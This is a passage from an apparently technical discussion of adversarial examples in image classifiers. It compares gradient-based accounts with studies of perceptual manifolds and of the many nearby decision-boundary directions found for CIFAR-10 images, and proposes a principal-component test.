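whereas the input gradient sums over the active ones. At a point of P, the off-subspace parts of these two vectors are independent, and in the running example the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04. Removing this direction would hardly weaken an off-subspace attack on that network. The directions also come from weights and activations, not from the images, so the experiment does not locate them relative to the data. And they make a weak attack by themselves: perturbations along them succeeded on 7.79% of digits, compared with about 1.9% for random directions, even at up to three times the length.

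*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also starts from the network's behaviour. It defines a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with confidence above a threshold, usually 0.9, and studies how the dimension of this set relates to robustness. In the 2023 network, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to an output of about 2.2. The set extends off P in every direction because a small enough step barely changes the output. Its dimension therefore describes the range of inputs that the network assigns to the class, which can be far wider than the range of the data.

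Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, counted the directions in which the boundary is close. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, then repeatedly for the shortest one orthogonal to all the earlier ones, up to 50 in total. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one perturbation to the next. For normally trained networks, the perturbations became visible to a person only after about the 50th. The boundary was usually close between these directions as well, although this result includes only samples with valid pixel values, which for normally trained networks could be as few as 40% of the total.

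A single input gradient could not produce this pattern. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine independent differences between its class scores. If pixel values are unbounded, a perturbation of any size that is orthogonal to the gradients of all nine leaves the prediction unchanged. Most of the 50 directions must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity, which the 2023 gradient bound does not describe.

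Fifty directions are also under 2% of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, and Paiton and colleagues did not compare them with the directions in which the images vary. A simple first test would be to project the fifty directions onto the principal components of the training set. If the mechanism in the theorems were the main cause, the perturbations should concentrate in the components with the least variance, and starting training with smaller weights should make the perturbations longer.
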